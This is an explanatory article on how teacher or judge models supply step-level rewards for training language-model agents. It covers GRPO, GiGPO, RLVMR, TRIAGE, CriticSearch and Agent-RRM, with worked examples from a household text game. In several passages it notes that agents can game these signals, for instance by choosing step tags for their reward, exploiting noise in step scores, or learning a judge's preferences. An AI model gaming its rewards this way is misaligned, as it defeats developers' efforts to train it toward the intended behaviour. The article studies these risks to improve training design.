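# Step-by-step rewards from a teacher model in training language-model agents: how they work, what they add, and how the teacher's biases are passed on

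## Why a reward at the end of a task says little about each step

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions. It reads a description of the situation, writes some reasoning and a command, receives the result, and continues until the task ends or it runs out of turns. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher rewards more likely. Usually the model receives a single reward at the end, based only on whether the task succeeded. A teacher model, normally stronger than the agent, can be used to add rewards for individual steps. It reads the record of an attempt and tags, judges or corrects the steps, and the developers convert those annotations into additional rewards.

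### A household task in ten steps

Many researchers train agents on simulated housework. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a text game in which the agent types commands such as "go to" and "put", and the game returns a sentence describing the result, or "Nothing happens" when a command fails. In one of its six task types, the agent must find an object, cool it in the fridge and put it in a given place. In the invented attempt below, the agent is told to cool a mug and put it on the shelf.

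| Step | Command | Result | Part in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 1 | a cup, a mug and a knife in view | needed |
| 2 | look | the same list again | wasted |
| 3 | take cup 1 from countertop 1 | cup in hand | mistake: the task needs a mug |
| 4 | put cup 1 on countertop 1 | hands empty | recovery |
| 5 | take mug 1 from countertop 1 | mug in hand | needed |
| 6 | go to fridge 1 | agent at the fridge | needed |
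| 7 | cool mug 1 with fridge 1 | mug cool | needed |
| 8 | go to diningtable 1 | an empty table | wasted |
| 9 | go to shelf 1 | agent at the shelf | needed |
| 10 | put mug 1 on shelf 1 | task complete | needed |

Each row is one step, a turn in which the agent writes some reasoning (not shown here) and then one command. The trajectory is the whole record of reasoning, commands and the game's replies. The game gave an outcome reward of 1 because the agent finished the task; otherwise the reward would have been 0.

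Agent tasks can take far more than ten steps. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ALFWorld attempt can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Software engineering attempts are longer still. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, cites one setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

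### How a reward changes the model

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The policy is the rule that assigns those probabilities. For each token in an attempt, policy-gradient training computes the small change to the model's weights that would have made that token more likely. It multiplies this change by a number that reflects how well the attempt went, then applies the result. The tokens become more likely in similar situations if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

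In REINFORCE, the simplest method of this family, the multiplier is the attempt's total reward. This works badly when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, because failed attempts then have no effect and each successful attempt makes every action in it more likely, whether or not the action helped. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the expected reward, makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the attempt did than expected.

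Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the agent's other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical problems, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training". The trainer samples a group of G attempts with rewards R₁ to R_G and gives attempt i the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

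where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. The full method also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalizes drift away from a reference model. Some trainers drop the division, since it gives very easy and very hard tasks extra weight. The advantage is then just the reward minus the group's average, which is the form that *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies to agents with success-or-failure rewards. The example below uses it too.

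### Four attempts at the mug task

Suppose the agent tries the mug task four times, and the attempt in the table above is the first.

| Attempt | What happens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the ten steps above | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | finds the mug and cools it, leaves it on the dining table, wanders until the limit | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | opens drawers until the limit | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | the six needed steps and nothing else | 1 | +0.5 |

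The average reward is 0.5, so the successes get +0.5 and the failures −0.5. (The standard deviation happens to be 0.5 as well, so the original formula with its division gives +1 and −1. The pattern is the same.)

The trainer now applies +0.5 to every token the agent wrote in attempt 1, but not to the text that came from the game. Cooling the mug gets +0.5, but so do looking at the countertop a second time and picking up the wrong object. The first four steps of attempt 2 are sound and identical to those of attempt 4, yet they receive −0.5 because of what the agent did afterwards. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps were responsible for a success or a failure.

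Giving every step in an attempt the same credit does not mean that GRPO teaches agents to waste steps. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) restates a standard result: with a baseline that does not depend on the attempt being scored, the average update points in the direction that raises the success rate. If a second look at the countertop makes no difference to success, it will be about as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, and over enough attempts the updates for and against it will cancel out. The problem with uniform credit is therefore partly noise. The rewards contain information about each step, but the trainer needs a great many attempts to extract it.

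How many more depends on the length of the task. Zhang estimates that at 100 turns the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn problem. This estimate comes from a rough scaling argument, not a measurement, but the ratio does seem to worsen as tasks get longer. That would explain why the same method does well on mathematics, where the model writes one long answer and only a few decisions matter.

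Even with more sampling, the outcome reward does not remove steps that are merely useless, because on average it neither encourages nor discourages them. An agent trained to perfect success on the mug task could still look twice at every countertop, as long as it finished before the limit.

A group of attempts provides no training signal when all of them succeed or all fail, because every reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. For an agent with success probability p and groups of G attempts, Bay and Yearick give the chance of this as p^G + (1−p)^G. An agent that is new to a hard task and succeeds 5% of the time would therefore learn nothing from about 66% of groups of eight, even if some steps in the failed attempts were sensible.

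Feng and colleagues tested whether giving credit to individual steps helps when everything else stays the same. Their method, GiGPO, finds situations the agent was in more than once, within one attempt or across the group, and compares the actions it took each time. In attempt 1, the agent stands at the countertop with empty hands before steps 2, 3 and 5. GiGPO discounts the final reward by the number of steps still to come. With a discount of 0.95 per step, looking again at step 2 gets a value of 0.66, taking the cup 0.70 and taking the mug 0.77, so the useful action gets the highest value. On two small models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated online store, with the same number of attempts and no additional model.

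That is fairly direct evidence that uniform credit hurts performance in practice. It also shows that a method can improve on uniform credit without a teacher, at least in environments where agents keep returning to the same places. GiGPO still depends on final results, so taking the mug in attempt 2 scores zero because that attempt failed later. It also has little to compare when attempts rarely pass through the same situation, as I would expect when an agent is editing a large program.

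### Rewards for single steps

A process reward is a reward for an individual step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a score that depends on the problem, the steps so far and the step itself. Trainers can use these scores with the outcome reward or instead of it. The scores have three main sources.

People can supply them, by reading a trajectory and marking each step as good, neutral or bad.

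Continuations can supply them too. The trainer returns to a point in the middle of a trajectory, lets the agent finish the task several times from there, and counts the successes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RRO*, write the reward of step t as

$$r_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R^{(j)}$$

where R⁽ʲ⁾ is the outcome of the j-th of m continuations after that step. Say that six of eight continuations succeed after step 1 of the mug task, six of eight after the redundant look, four of eight once the agent holds the cup, and six of eight after it has put the cup back. The success rate runs 0.75, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75. The look changed nothing, the mistake cost 0.25 and the recovery won it back.

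These numbers are invented, and real ones would be noisier. With eight continuations, each estimate has a standard error of 0.15 or more, so a drop of 0.25 could easily be chance. Running eight continuations after each of the ten steps would also take 80 partial attempts to label a single trajectory. Before each attempt, the trainer has to restore the environment to its earlier state, and Zhang points out that feeding the old text back to the model does not restore anything outside the model.

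The third source is a teacher model, which reads the trajectory as a person would. It can label all ten steps in one pass, without restoring the environment.

These sources can disagree even when each works well, because a step label can measure either correctness or value. Liu and colleagues distinguish correctness, which is whether the step was right in itself, from value, which is how likely success is from that point. They note that a logically correct step does not always raise the chance of success. Continuations measure value for the particular agent that runs them. People and teachers mostly judge correctness, or whatever they are instructed to judge.

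### From mathematics to agents

Step labels were first used in mathematics, where people supplied them. The standard reference is a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues. According to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), the study found that, on a set of competition problems, a reward model trained on step labels significantly outperformed one trained on final answers alone. Training on steps took 800,000 human labels, released as the dataset PRM800K.

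Automatic methods for labeling steps followed in 2023 and 2024. Math-Shepherd scored each step of a solution by how often continuations from it reached the right answer. OmegaPRM reduced the computation by using binary search to find the first error, so a ten-step solution needs about four checks instead of ten. This search works well for a proof in which one false line invalidates the rest, but less well for the mug task, where the agent's mistake at step 3 was gone by step 4.

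Apart from some earlier examples, credit assignment methods for agents began to appear in 2025. One was AgentPRM, which learned the value of each step from trajectories in web shopping and text games. By the end of July 2026, Zhang had counted 56 core methods of credit assignment for language models, 31 of them for agents or for both agents and reasoning.

Human step labels did not carry over to agent training. Chen and colleagues call their price one that "no agentic setting can pay per task". For example, the ALFWorld runs in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) sample 16 groups of eight attempts at a time, with up to 50 steps each, or as many as 6,400 steps per round. If every attempt ran to full length, 800,000 labels would cover 125 rounds. The usual approach is to label only a sample of steps by hand, train a process reward model on it, and let the model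 label the rest. But such models often generalize poorly to unfamiliar domains, as Liu and colleagues report, so a new environment may need new labels. The agent also changes as it trains, so labels collected from its early attempts fit its later ones less and less.

A teacher model removes most of that work and gives feedback on every step, even in groups where every attempt failed, but training then depends on the teacher's judgment. The benefit is less settled than results from mathematics suggest. Liu and colleagues find that process rewards are often more effective than outcome rewards for choosing among candidate solutions. They see a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better and models may exploit noise in the step scores. Zhang classes judge models' verdicts as proxies for credit until someone has checked them against continuations or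 controlled changes to a step.

Even a careful teacher changes what the agent learns to do. In the mug task, the outcome reward does not penalize a second look at the countertop. A teacher that marks the look as wasted adds a preference for fewer steps. That is probably welcome here, but the same preference would make the agent fail a task where a second look would have caught an error.

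## Having the teacher tag steps and letting rules assign the reward

A developer who worries about a teacher's preferences can have it tag each step by type, such as planning or exploring, rather than judge whether the step was good. A short program then turns the tag into a reward. Tagging a step is usually easier than judging how good it is, and anyone can read the program to see what it rewards.

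In RLVMR, the agent tags each of its own steps, and a program applies a rule to the tagged step. In TRIAGE, a second model labels the steps, and the program only looks up a fixed reward for each label. A rule that checks the step against the game's record can withhold the reward when the tag is wrong, but a lookup doesn't check the label, so every wrong label produces a wrong reward.

### An agent that tags its own steps

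Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed *RLVMR* to stop training from reinforcing inefficient or muddled reasoning whenever an attempt happens to succeed. The agent tags its steps with labels such as planning, exploration and reflection, and rules written in code reward the tagged steps that contribute to solving the task. Training combines these rewards with the outcome reward. Like GRPO, it uses no critic, a second network that estimates expected reward.

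The rules only work if the agent writes tags that a program can read, and a small model may not do so reliably without practice. Developers can start with a short phase of supervised imitation, called a cold start, before reinforcement learning. A teacher adds tags to a sample of trajectories, and the agent learns to reproduce the tagged text. After that, the agent tags its own steps, and a small penalty for missing or malformed tags can maintain the format. The teacher tags only the initial sample, so a longer training run doesn't require more tagging from it.

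The mug task shows what such rules can and cannot do. The rules here are illustrative:

| Tag | The step earns 1 if |
|---|---|
| planning | the attempt succeeds |
| exploring | the result shows an object or place that is new in this attempt |
| reflecting | the previous command failed and the next one works |
| monitoring (carrying out a plan) | never; these steps earn 0 |

The trainer needs some way of mixing these rewards with the outcome. A simple one compares each step's reward with the average for steps that carry the same tag, and gives the two parts equal weight:

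$$A_t = \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{outcome}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_t - \bar r_{\text{tag}}\right)$$

The outcome advantage of the first attempt was +0.5. Taking the tag averages over that attempt alone, to keep the arithmetic short, gives these values:

| Step | Command | Tag | Step reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 1 | exploring | 1 | +0.42 |
| 2 | look | exploring | 0 | −0.08 |
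| 3 | take cup 1 | monitoring | 0 | +0.25 |
| 4 | put cup 1 back | reflecting | 0 | +0.25 |
| 5 | take mug 1 | monitoring | 0 | +0.25 |
| 6 | go to fridge 1 | monitoring | 0 | +0.25 |
| 7 | cool mug 1 | monitoring | 0 | +0.25 |
| 8 | go to diningtable 1 | exploring | 1 | +0.42 |
| 9 | go to shelf 1 | monitoring | 0 | +0.25 |
| 10 | put mug 1 on shelf 1 | monitoring | 0 | +0.25 |

The redundant look now has a negative advantage, even though the attempt succeeded. The rules work less well for the other steps. Taking the wrong object gets the same credit as taking the right one, because the game accepted both commands. Putting the cup back earns nothing, because the rule for reflection requires a failed command and the game never reported one. The pointless trip to the dining table scores higher than cooling the mug, because the agent had not been there before.

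A developer could fix some of this with extra rules, such as one that compares the object in the agent's hand with the object named in the task. But writing such rules takes knowledge of the particular game. This is feasible in ALFWorld, where commands follow a few templates, but much harder when the agent is editing a large program, because nobody can list in advance which edits count as progress.

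The trainer compares each step with the average for its tag. If it compared all ten steps with one average, exploring steps would score higher than monitoring steps regardless of their content, and the agent would learn to write "exploring" more often. Comparing within tags reduces the incentive to choose tags for their reward but doesn't remove it. For example, an agent that tagged its second look as monitoring would get +0.25 for it instead of −0.08.

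### What RLVMR achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. ScienceWorld is a text game of science experiments, with 30 tasks in ten categories. It gives rewards for partial progress, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026). *RLVMR* reports state-of-the-art results on both benchmarks and an 83.6% success rate for the 7-billion-parameter model on the hardest unseen split. The trained agents also repeated themselves less and recovered better from errors.

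Agents may not need tags to do well on these games. A month earlier, *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported completion rates of 97.78% on ALFWorld and 79.92% on ScienceWorld for an agent that was rewarded only for finishing, with no human annotation. These figures can't be used to rank the two methods, because the 83.6% comes from the hardest split and the test conditions may differ in other ways. But since an agent can score well without tags, a high score is weak evidence for tagging. The drop in redundant actions is stronger evidence, because step rewards of this kind should reduce such actions, while outcome rewards discourage them only weakly.

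### A judge that assigns roles

*TRIAGE* (2026) uses a judge model, rather than the agent, to label steps during training. The judge is given the task, one step with its result, and up to five steps on either side, but not whether the attempt succeeded. It writes a short note of evidence, such as "repeat with no new information", and assigns the step one of four roles. The judge in the main experiments was Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, only slightly larger than the 7-billion-parameter policy being trained. A judge of that size may be enough because it only has to sort steps into four roles and is shown what happened next.

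A program then adds a fixed amount to the advantage of the whole attempt:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \lambda\, c_{\text{role}}$$

Here c is a constant for the role and λ sets the strength of the correction. *TRIAGE* uses λ = 0.2 on ALFWorld and WebShop and 0.4 on Search-QA, where the agent answers questions by running searches. The outcome advantage of the mug attempt is +1 in this case, because *TRIAGE* keeps the division by the standard deviation. One reasonable labeling of the ten steps gives:

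| Role | What the step does | c | Steps | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decisive progress | completes a required part of the task | 1 | 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | +1.20 |
| useful exploration | reveals relevant information | 0.5 | 1 | +1.10 |
| no progress | changes nothing and does no harm | −0.1 | 4, 8 | +0.98 |
| regression | does harm, or repeats without new information | −0.5 | 2, 3 | +0.90 |

(The trainer afterwards rescales the values across the whole batch, which keeps their order.)

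These corrections are small in any one attempt but add up over many. Picking up the wrong cup still gets +0.90. In the second attempt, which failed after the agent had cooled the mug, the cooling step gets −0.80 instead of −1. Over many attempts, the outcome credits for a useless second look cancel out, but the −0.1 for its role applies every time. The role term therefore determines whether training encourages or discourages steps that make no difference to success. It also provides a training signal when every attempt in a group succeeds or every one fails.

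A consistent labeling error does not cancel either. *TRIAGE* makes the condition exact. Let δ be the difference between a step's true advantage and the advantage of the whole attempt. Adding the role term changes the mean squared error of the estimated advantage by

$$\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2] - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,\delta)$$

The estimate improves only if the constants rise and fall with the true differences and λ is small enough. If the judge's labels are unrelated to the true differences, they make the estimate worse however small λ is.

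*TRIAGE* also argues that the role term works as a baseline and so leaves the average update unchanged. This is wrong because a baseline must not depend on the action being scored, and the role does. The role term adds a separate objective to training, through which the policy can learn the judge's preferences.

### Results and ablations

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The figures below are success rates in percent, averaged over ten training runs.

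| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6 | 70.1 |
| GRPO with twice as many training steps | 83.7 | 73.4 |
| GiGPO | 87.8 | 74.3 |
| Same judge, one progress score per step | 84.8 | 72.1 |
| *TRIAGE* | 87.5 | 77.2 |
| *TRIAGE* without the exploration bonus | 85.8 | 75.5 |
| *TRIAGE* without the regression penalty | 81.4 | 73.1 |
| *TRIAGE*, judge's reasoning mode off | 76.8 | 65.4 |

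Longer training does not explain the gain. Calling the judge made each training step take about 1.9 times as long, but GRPO still fell 3.8 points short on both tasks when given twice as many steps. Having the judge tag steps with roles also worked better than having the same judge give a progress score between −1 and 1, more clearly on WebShop than on ALFWorld. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved further, from 45.2% to 56.4% on ALFWorld and from 37.5% to 55.9% on WebShop.

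The comparison with GiGPO gives weaker support for using a judge. GiGPO, which compares actions taken in recurring situations, matches *TRIAGE* on ALFWorld without a second model. It falls behind on WebShop and does not work on Search-QA, where the retrieved documents make almost every situation new. A judge should be most useful in that kind of environment, but the evidence is limited. *TRIAGE* raised success on Search-QA from 43.3% to 48.1%, with only one run of each method.

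Most of the improvement comes from penalizing regressions, and most regressions were repetitions. In three ALFWorld attempts by GRPO-trained agents, human annotators labeled 48% of steps as regressions. One agent looking for an apple to cool examined the same fridge 15 times in a row and still finished the task, so GRPO would have reinforced all 15 checks. Agents trained with *TRIAGE* took 21.9 steps per completed ALFWorld task, compared with 24.5 for agents trained with GRPO.

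The bottom row of the table shows that the judge made the agent worse than no judge at all when its reasoning mode was off. An audit of 135 steps from 18 attempts suggests why. It scored each judge by F1, which combines the share of true regressions the judge found with the share of its regression labels that were right. On regressions inside successful attempts, the judge scored 86 with reasoning on and 29 with it off. On regressions inside failed attempts, it scored 81 even with reasoning off. Without reasoning, the judge missed repetition mainly in successful attempts, which is where GRPO rewards it. There were only 35 such steps, so the scores are rough, but the gap is too wide to be explained by sample size.

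### Where the teacher still decides

The choice of tags partly determines what the agent will learn. None of the four roles fits step 4 of the mug task, in which the agent puts the wrong cup back. A judge might call this step decisive because it frees the agent's hand, no progress because the agent ends where it began, or regression because the command handles the wrong object. The added advantage ranges from +0.2 to −0.1 depending on the label. The regression role is too broad, since it gives a wrong purchase and a harmless second glance the same penalty. Whoever writes the categories makes these choices, so a developer who lets the teacher propose them gives it influence over the reward beyond labeling steps.

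The constants also reflect preferences. *TRIAGE* never tuned them, and it chose λ based on success on training tasks. The method tolerates moderate changes, but doubling both λ and the regression penalty on WebShop cut success from 77.2% to 71.8%, probably because each mislabeled step then did more damage.

Borderline labels are harder to control. In the three audited ALFWorld attempts, the annotators marked five walks to a place the task required as decisive progress, and the judge gave all five a different role. Steps 6 and 9 of the mug attempt are walks of the same kind. The label for the second look, at step 2, is just as uncertain. The annotators labeled a first "examine" straight after arriving at a countertop as useful exploration, but a first "examine" straight after opening a fridge as a repeat. The look at step 2 gains 0.1 if it counts as exploration and loses 0.1 if it counts as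 a repeat. The game's record is identical either way, so a program cannot choose the label unless someone first decides what counts as new information. Two annotators working separately agreed on 88.1% of the labels.

A program could easily catch some of the judge's errors. In both successful WebShop attempts in the audit, the judge labeled the click that completed the purchase as regression, although its instructions defined buying the correct item as decisive. Under *TRIAGE*'s rule, that click lost 0.1 instead of gaining 0.2. The store records successful purchases, so one line of code could have overruled the label. A sensible design would let the judge label the steps and then have a program check the labels against the environment's record wherever possible.

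A step can be labelled correctly and satisfy the rule without having helped. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* argues that most process rewards go to steps that resemble retrieval, reflection or verification, without any estimate of whether those steps contributed to success. It instead estimates a step's contribution by intervening on it, for instance by deleting it. The trip to the dining table, for example, was real exploration of a new place, but the attempt would have gone better without it. *TRIAGE* acknowledges that its own roles have this limitation and says that only interventions in the environment could prove a step necessary.

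The teacher can also pass on its biases through the wording of the cold-start data. Supervised imitation raises the probability of every token in the training text, not just the tags. If a step contains 60 tokens of reasoning and 3 tokens of tag, about 95% of what the agent learns to reproduce is the reasoning. This does little harm when the teacher only inserts tags into text the agent wrote. But when the teacher rewrites the reasoning to suit the tags, the agent also copies the teacher's phrasing, planning habits and perhaps other traits, which no rule about new objects or failed commands will detect. Developers can limit this by keeping the agent's own words and training only on the tag tokens, but the agent may then learn to write the tags without the reasoning that should go with them.

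## Having the teacher judge or correct each step

Besides naming the type of each step, a teacher can judge whether the step was good, describe what was wrong with it, or produce a better version. This gives the agent more information than a tag, and the developer does not have to write rules for each environment. The drawback is that the teacher's opinion determines the reward directly, with no program in between.

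| Form of annotation | What the teacher reads | What it produces | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict after the attempt | the finished attempt, sometimes with the correct answer | good or bad for each step | one call per attempt |
| Verdict from the next observation | one action and what followed it | good, neutral or bad | one or more calls per step |
| Critique and score | the finished attempt | written criticism and one number for the attempt | one call per attempt |
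| Corrected reasoning | the current situation and the agent's reasoning | approval or a rewritten version | one call per step |
| Token probabilities | the agent's text | a probability for each token | one pass over the text, with nothing to write |

A developer can also collect verdicts or scores once, train a smaller model to reproduce them, and stop calling the teacher.

### Verdicts on a finished attempt

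In *CriticSearch*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each attempt, a language model reads the question, the whole attempt and the correct answer, and marks every search as good or bad. They call this model a critic, but it is an ordinary language model with fixed weights, not the kind of critic that GRPO omits. Its instructions define a good search as one that contributed to the answer or returned something partly useful, and a bad search as one that repeats an earlier search, goes in the wrong direction, or fails because of unclear wording. The critic writes an analysis, then gives its marks as a list of ones and zeros.

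The trainer divides one unit of credit equally among the good searches and mixes it with the outcome advantage:

$$A_t = \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{r_t}{\sum_u r_u} + \tfrac{3}{4}A_{\text{outcome}}$$

Here r is 1 for a good search and 0 for a bad one. The full formula also has a small constant that prevents division by zero. A weight of one quarter worked best of the three tested.

Suppose a developer used the same formula on the ten-step mug attempt, and the critic approved the six needed steps and the recovery, seven in all. With an outcome advantage of +1, each good step gets 0.79 and each bad one 0.75. If only one step had been good, it would have got 1.00. The critic's verdicts therefore have less effect on each step as attempts get longer. This hardly mattered in the *CriticSearch* experiments, which allowed at most four rounds of searching, but a developer would need a different formula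 for tasks of 50 steps.

The agents were Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The figures below are percentages of exactly correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions that require several facts.

| Critic used in training | 3B agent | 7B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, same size as the agent | 34.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.5 | 37.7 |

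A critic no larger than the agent added about three points. With a larger critic, the 7B agent's average fell, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger critics work better. Its scores rose on three of the four question sets but fell 6.4 points on the fourth, Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. That drop amounts to eight answers and may be noise.

Some of the gain probably comes from more stable training. Training with outcome rewards alone collapsed after about 400 of the planned 800 training steps, and the reported results use the last version saved before a collapse. The agents without a critic may therefore have had much less training. Avoiding a collapse is valuable, but the comparison does not show how much the verdicts improved learning per training step.

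The critic added little training time. For the 3B agent, a critic of the same size lengthened each training step from 68 to 80 seconds. For the 7B agent, the step time fell from 115 to 111 seconds, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to fewer redundant searches.

### Whether to show the teacher the outcome and the answer

*CriticSearch* tests how much giving the critic the correct answer helps. The agent averaged 38.4 when the 7B critic received the answer, 36.6 when it did not, and 35.3 with no critic, so more than half of the gain depended on the answer. On HotpotQA, the set used for training, the agent did slightly better when the critic did not receive the answer (44.9 against 44.2), so the benefit appeared only on the other three sets.

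In both versions the critic read the whole attempt. This helps because a search that looks like a detour may supply a fact the agent uses later. But it also means the critic judges each decision with information the agent did not have. In one sample attempt in the paper, the agent had to name a rock band that formed in Oxford and reached number 5 in the UK charts. Its first search returned a page that described Radiohead as the most notable Oxford act and also mentioned Supergrass, the correct answer. The agent checked Radiohead, then Supergrass. A critic that knows the answer could reasonably mark the Radiohead search as a step in the wrong direction, although it was a sensible guess at the time.

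One such verdict does little harm. Over many different questions, the more plausible guess will be right more often and earn more credit. The risk is greater when training repeats the same questions, because the agent can learn to search for a known answer without any evidence for it.

Hiding the outcome also helps because a judge that knows an attempt succeeded may approve most of the steps, and its labels then repeat the outcome reward instead of adding to it. *TRIAGE* withholds the result from its judge but shows it the next few steps, which is a reasonable compromise. The correct answer is worth providing when a plausible but false result could mislead the judge. Household tasks often have no such answer, only a test of whether the goal was reached.

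A developer can also use the judge without trusting its verdicts. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, the judge only selects a segment of the attempt, and new continuations determine the credit.

### Verdicts from the next observation

Sometimes the environment's immediate response is enough to judge an action. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a judge model the action and what followed it, such as a command's output, a changed screen or a user's reply. The judge votes +1, 0 or −1. For example, an error message counts against the action and a passing test counts in its favor. The trainer can collect several votes to reduce noise. Wang and colleagues used three for agents that operate a graphical interface and one for the others.

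The judge needs neither the final result nor a correct answer, so it can label steps while an attempt is still running, or in an assistant already in use, where nobody scores the outcome. There, it can treat a user's repeated request as a sign that the first response was unsatisfactory.

However, the next observation shows only a step's immediate consequences. In the mug task, the second look at the countertop returns a correct list of objects. A judge given only the command and the list cannot detect that the agent already had this information. Similarly, when the agent goes to the dining table, nothing in the game's reply shows that the shelf would have been a better place to go. Adding earlier steps to the judge's input would fix the first case and perhaps the second, but it would also make the input longer.

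Wang and colleagues compared agents trained on the outcome alone with agents that also received the judge's votes. A 4-billion-parameter agent that solved competition mathematics problems with tools scored 0.25 with the votes and 0.19 without them. An 8-billion-parameter agent that operated a graphical interface scored 0.33 with the votes and 0.31 without them. The second difference is small, and that agent was tested on tasks from its training set, so the result is weak evidence that it learned anything general.

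The judges in these experiments were about the same size as the agents. In separate experiments with a personal assistant, an 8B judge trained a 4B agent about as quickly as a 4B judge did. Judging an action from its visible result may be easy enough that a stronger teacher adds little. Tasks where the result is hard to interpret could still need a stronger teacher.

### Written criticism and a score

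A verdict on a step can be used to make that step more or less likely, but it doesn't include what the agent should have done instead. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Agent-RRM, a reward model that also explains its judgment. It reads a finished attempt without seeing the correct answer, reasons about it, writes a short critique of its flaws, and gives the whole attempt a score between 0 and 1. The score is not a process reward, since every step of the attempt shares it. The critique can point to a particular step, and the agent can use it to try again.

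They tested three ways of using this output on Qwen3-8B:

- Reagent-C involves no training. The agent makes an attempt, reads the critique and makes a second attempt.
- Reagent-R trains the agent on the outcome reward plus 0.3 times the score.
- Reagent-U uses the same reward, but the agent makes a second attempt after reading the critique of its first. The trainer compares all first and second attempts at a task in one group.

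The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks. The text-only version of GAIA tests general assistants, WebWalkerQA requires navigating websites, and xbench and Bamboogle require searching for and combining facts.

| Method | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 21.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 53.6 |
| Reagent-C | 25.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 | 61.6 |
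| Training on outcomes only | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 61.6 |
| Reagent-R | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 72.8 |
| Reagent-U | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 76.8 |

The score helped most on xbench and Bamboogle. On GAIA it added 2.9 points, or three of 103 questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the agent did slightly worse with the score than with outcomes alone, although Fan and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all benchmarks.

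Adding the critique improved GAIA results more than adding the score did. The agent received no critiques in the Reagent-U tests, so what it learned from corrected attempts must have carried over to first attempts. If a first attempt fails and the corrected one succeeds, the trainer makes the corrected text more likely, but directly only when the agent has just read a critique. First attempts can also improve because the same weights produce them.

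Reagent-U also trains on two attempts for each one that Reagent-R samples, so some of its lead may come from the extra attempts. A fair test would double the number of attempts Reagent-R gets.

### Training a smaller model to replace the teacher

Agent-RRM replaces a larger teacher, GPT-OSS-120B. Fan and colleagues collected attempts from several agents, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so that the data would include many kinds of mistake. GPT-OSS-120B then wrote an analysis, a critique and a score for each attempt. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these annotations, first by imitation on 28,000 examples and then by reinforcement learning on another 90,000. The resulting 8B model did all the judging during agent training.

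A developer can build a process reward model in the same way, by asking the teacher to label every step instead of scoring the whole attempt. The main advantage is that it's cheaper, because the developer pays for the teacher's labels once and can reuse the reward model in later runs, on local hardware and with no limit on the number of calls. The reward model also stays the same throughout a run, whereas a company may change a commercial teacher partway through.

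Whether this saves money depends on how long training lasts. At 128 attempts per round, the teacher would take about 920 rounds to annotate 118,000 attempts directly, so for a single short run it would be cheaper to call the teacher throughout. *CriticSearch* found that an ordinary model of the agent's size gave useful verdicts without special training, which suggests an option cheaper than either. A developer should try that before paying for a large set of labels.

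Labels collected once also go out of date as the agent changes, while a teacher used throughout training can annotate the agent's current attempts. A model that replaces the teacher inherits its mistakes and adds new ones where it fails to reproduce the teacher's judgment. Fan and colleagues' main comparisons do not include an agent trained directly on the 120B model's scores, so it is unclear how much replacing the teacher reduced accuracy.

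### Correcting the agent's reasoning

Verdicts and scores can only strengthen behavior that the agent already shows sometimes, so there is very little to reward if the agent almost never reasons correctly. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a teacher rewrite the agent's reasoning and training the agent to imitate the rewritten version.

Their main task was a card game called Points24. The agent looks at a picture of four playing cards and must build a formula that equals 24, adding one number or symbol per step. A correct formula earns a reward of 10, and an illegal move or a wrong formula gets a reward of -1. The agent was LLaVA-7B, a model that processes images as well as text.

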